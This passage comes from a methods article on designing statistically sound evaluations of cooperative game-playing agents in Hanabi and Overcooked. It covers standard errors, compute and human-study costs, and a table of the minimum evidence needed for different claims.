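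The lowest cell's score is misleading if each cell contains only a few games. Suppose an agent is equally good in 100 cells and luck gives each cell's average a standard error of 5 points. The lowest score will then be, on average, about 13 points below the agent's true level. Researchers can check whether a weakness is real by replaying the worst cells from the first results with new games and seeing whether the scores stay low.

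Even if an agent succeeds with all 20 randomly chosen partners, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes about 60 partners without a failure.

### What a full design costs

Most of the computing time with simulated partners goes to training. Forkel and colleagues report that 5,000 Hanabi games take about a quarter of a second to play, while training one agent for two-player Hanabi takes more than 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents to check one method in one game, which took up to 9 GPU-hours per agent, or nearly 1,600 in total.

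Overcooked takes less compute. Jha and colleagues' software runs 10 million training steps a minute, so a run of 3 billion steps takes about five hours on one GPU. The largest design in the table of standard errors has ten agents per method, 20 partners and 100 layouts. If every agent and partner trains on many layouts, the comparison needs 40 training runs, or 200 GPU-hours. The 40,000 test games would add only a few minutes at that speed.

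Methods that train a new agent in each kitchen take far more compute. Ten runs in each of 100 kitchens would take 5,000 GPU-hours per method, not counting the training partners that a method like FCP needs in each kitchen. But ten runs per kitchen are unnecessary, because every kitchen gets a new agent. One run in each of 100 kitchens takes as long as five runs in each of 20, and in the invented example it cuts the combined error from seeds and layouts from 9.1 to 4.2 points. Researchers still need several runs in a few kitchens to learn how much the seed matters.

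Training the held-out partners can take more compute than training the tested agents. Training 20 partners in each of 100 kitchens would take 10,000 GPU-hours at the same length of training. Wang and colleagues rate the partners from their ZSC-Eval toolkit as easy to extend and needing few resources, and hand-written partners as hard to extend and needing many. That ranking may reverse when there are many kitchens, because a hand-written partner that can navigate new kitchens needs no further training.

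Tests with people are expensive mainly because each person can play only a few games. Jha and colleagues paid 80 people minimum wage for about half an hour each, or 40 hours in total, and tested only two kitchens because of the cost. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay would come to $600, so the main expenses may be recruitment fees and the researchers' time.

The same 40 hours could support a broader claim if 60 people each played in ten of 60 kitchens, once with each method, at two minutes per game including a short rating. If people vary as much as the artificial partners in the invented example, the standard error would be about 7 points, compared with at least 28 for any study in two kitchens. However, this plan compares only two methods, whereas Jha and colleagues compared several, and it gives little information about any one kitchen. Because people improve with practice, half of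 them should start with one method and half with the other.

### A cheaper plan

Researchers who can't run the full design can begin with a pilot of three seeds, five partners and ten layouts, then use the remaining budget to add more of whichever contributes the most variance. For example, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* found little difference between five training seeds, so it used one seed each for later comparisons.

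The test also doesn't need to include every combination of partner and layout. Each partner could play in a random 20 of the 100 layouts, provided that both methods face the same combinations. That cuts the number of test games by 80 percent, which helps little when training takes most of the compute but more when the partners are people or language models billed per message.

For the final check with people, researchers can use a random subset of the test layouts. Choosing only those where the new method did best in simulation would bring back the selection effect.

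### Matching the claim to the evidence

The numbers in this table are based on the variances from the invented example and are meant to give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 20 points. Detecting a smaller or more variable gain requires larger numbers. Each method needs at least ten training runs unless the table lists a different number. In every case, both methods get the same tuning, and the researchers fix the partners and layouts before seeing any results.

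| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| A scores higher than B with its training partner in one kitchen | Ten runs of each method in that kitchen |
| A's agents work better with agents from other runs of the same method | 20 runs of each method, divided into ten separate pairs |
| A works better with unfamiliar artificial partners in one kitchen | 30 partners of several kinds, none of them trained with A or B |
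| A works better with people in one kitchen | 60 people, each playing four games with each method |
| A's trained agents do better in new kitchens with a familiar partner | 40 held-out kitchens, with no further training |
| A is the better method to retrain for each new kitchen | 40 kitchens, with one run of each method in each |
| A works better with new partners in new kitchens | 20 partners and 100 kitchens, fully crossed |
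| A works better with people in new kitchens | 60 people spread over 60 kitchens, each playing in ten |
| A rarely fails with new partners | 60 randomly chosen partners without a failure, for a rate below 5 percent |
| A is better at cooperation in general | Tests with new partners in at least six different games, with A ahead in all of them (equally good methods would produce a clean sweep 3 percent of the time) |
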